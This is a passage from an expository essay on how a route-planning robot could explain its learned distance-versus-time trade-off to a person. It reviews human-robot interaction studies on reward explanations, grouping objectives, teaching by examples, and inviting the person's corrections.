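|---|---|---|
| Robot has the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

When the robot's priorities differed from the participant's, the odds of a correct judgement were 0.36 times as high as when they matched (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.70), but participants were about as confident. Without an explanation, a typical participant would more often than not accept a plan that didn't suit their assigned priorities. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (interval 0.09 to 0.74).

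This is good evidence for telling people which routes were rejected and how large each difference was. But the study can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the extra information, because only the group with explanations saw figures for the alternatives. They could use these to work out each alternative's price and compare it with that of the robot's plan.

The researchers assigned the participants' priorities, and the explanations described the robot's own trade-offs. Someone who hears a description of their own driving has no assigned priorities to compare it with, and may never have thought about how many extra minutes they would drive to save a kilometre. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would judge the sentence about B.

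### When there are many objectives

One rate is easy to state, but Ziebart and colleagues' model of taxi drivers had 22 totals for each route, and few people would listen to that many. Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of describing a robot's reward function in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Giving them direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving all or nearly all of it increased their mental workload. Summaries that grouped features worked better than the remaining methods, and in the most complex cases they also reduced workload.

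For distance and time, the robot should therefore just state the rate. With more objectives, it can group those with similar weights. Suppose a person would accept 3 extra minutes to avoid a traffic light, 2.8 to avoid a level crossing and 0.2 to avoid a speed bump. If the robot groups lights and crossings as "stops" and says the person would accept about 2.9 extra minutes to avoid each one, it is off by only 0.1 minutes for either. Adding speed bumps to the group would lower the average to 2 minutes, which is ten times the correct value for a speed bump.

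Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, automate this grouping by maximising

informativeness − k × complexity

Informativeness is how much information about the reward the groups preserve, and complexity is how much detail they keep about the original features. A larger k gives fewer, broader groups. In experiments with a grid-navigation task and a task of collecting coloured samples, more complex explanations were associated with higher workload, and explanations that distorted the reward more were associated with poorer understanding of which features mattered. Distortion was also related to how well people understood the behaviour the reward would produce, but only in the navigation task. The researchers note that the pictures explaining the colour task were more complicated.

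They measured people's understanding of the features by asking them to rank the features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise rankings that appear in both the person's list and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true order is distance, time, lights and the person answers distance, lights, time, the lists share two pairwise rankings out of four, so the score is 0.5. This is a poor test for a robot that reports exchange rates, because the order of the weights can change with the units. The robot could instead ask the person to predict which route someone with the stated rate would take.

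*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) found that agreement about features and weights is partly separate from agreement about behaviour. A person may therefore remember the trade-off rate correctly and still be surprised by the routes it implies.

### Showing the trade-off through examples

The robot can make the consequences clearer by giving examples. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studies how a self-driving car could show passengers its trade-off between safety and efficiency. On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one behave the same way, so the program looks for situations that distinguish them, such as merging into a lane where another car is close by.

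To choose the examples, the program has to model how people learn from them. A perfect learner would rule out every set of weights under which the car's path was not exactly optimal. People can't judge paths that precisely, so the researchers also tried models in which a person keeps any weights that nearly fit, or considers poorly fitting weights less likely without ruling them out. Examples chosen with one of these approximate models helped people predict the car's behaviour significantly better than examples chosen for a perfect learner. Examples chosen with the other approximate models did about as well as those for a perfect learner. Examples also worked best when they covered every kind of behaviour, so people needed to see the car merge behind another car as well as in front of one.

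For the driver who took B, the robot could say, "I'd expect you to drive 2 km further to save 10 minutes, but not to save 1 minute. For anything from 2 to 8 minutes, I can't tell yet." With λ between 1 and 4, two extra kilometres are worth between 2 and 8 minutes, so both predictions hold throughout the range. The driver can also disagree with these predictions, even if the phrase "worth between one and four minutes" means little to them.

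### Letting the person object

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah argue that a robot learning a person's reward function should explain what it has learned so far. People who can see the gaps in the robot's understanding can teach it more efficiently. For this to work with routes, the robot has to connect each of the person's objections to the part of the calculation it affects.

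| The person's reply | What the robot should do | Value of saving a kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't know about the motorway." | Drop the comparison with C | At most 4 minutes |
| "I thought the main road took 13 minutes." | Use 13 minutes for B in both comparisons | 0.25 to 5.5 minutes |
| "I hate motorways." | Add motorways as an objective and ask how many minutes the person would accept to avoid one | At most 4 minutes for now |
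| "I'd never spend more than two minutes on that." | Lower the upper limit | 1 to 2 minutes |
| "I had to stop at a shop on the main road." | Leave this drive out | Unknown |

Asking "Is that right?" is a weak way to invite these replies, because a person may say yes out of politeness or because the description sounds plausible. Suppose people agree with 90 per cent of correct descriptions and 60 per cent of wrong ones. If the robot is 50 per cent sure of its description, a yes raises its confidence only to 60 per cent, while a no lowers it to 20 per cent. The robot should treat a yes as weak evidence unless it knows that people usually reject wrong descriptions.

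The experiments with reward explanations don't establish how often people would object to a wrong description of their own priorities, because the participants were learning about a robot's. A researcher could test this by giving some drivers the range that fits their trips and others a clearly wrong one, such as "at least ten minutes", and comparing how often each group objects. Repeating the test with "distance is twice as important as travel time" and its opposite would show whether people can correct a bare ratio.

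Until then, the robot can ask about facts, such as "Did you know that the motorway would have saved four minutes?" It can also ask the person to choose between two new routes before it tells them its estimate. Merker and colleagues' experiments suggest that what a robot says before a question can change how people answer it, so a person who has just heard "about two minutes per kilometre" may try to give an answer consistent with that.

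Even if the robot describes a past trade-off accurately, the person may not want the same one on the next trip. They may reply, "Yes, but I was late that day, and normally I'd rather take the short way." The robot should then keep its description of that drive and use a higher λ for ordinary days. If it doesn't know how much higher, it can ask how many extra minutes the person would normally accept to save two kilometres.
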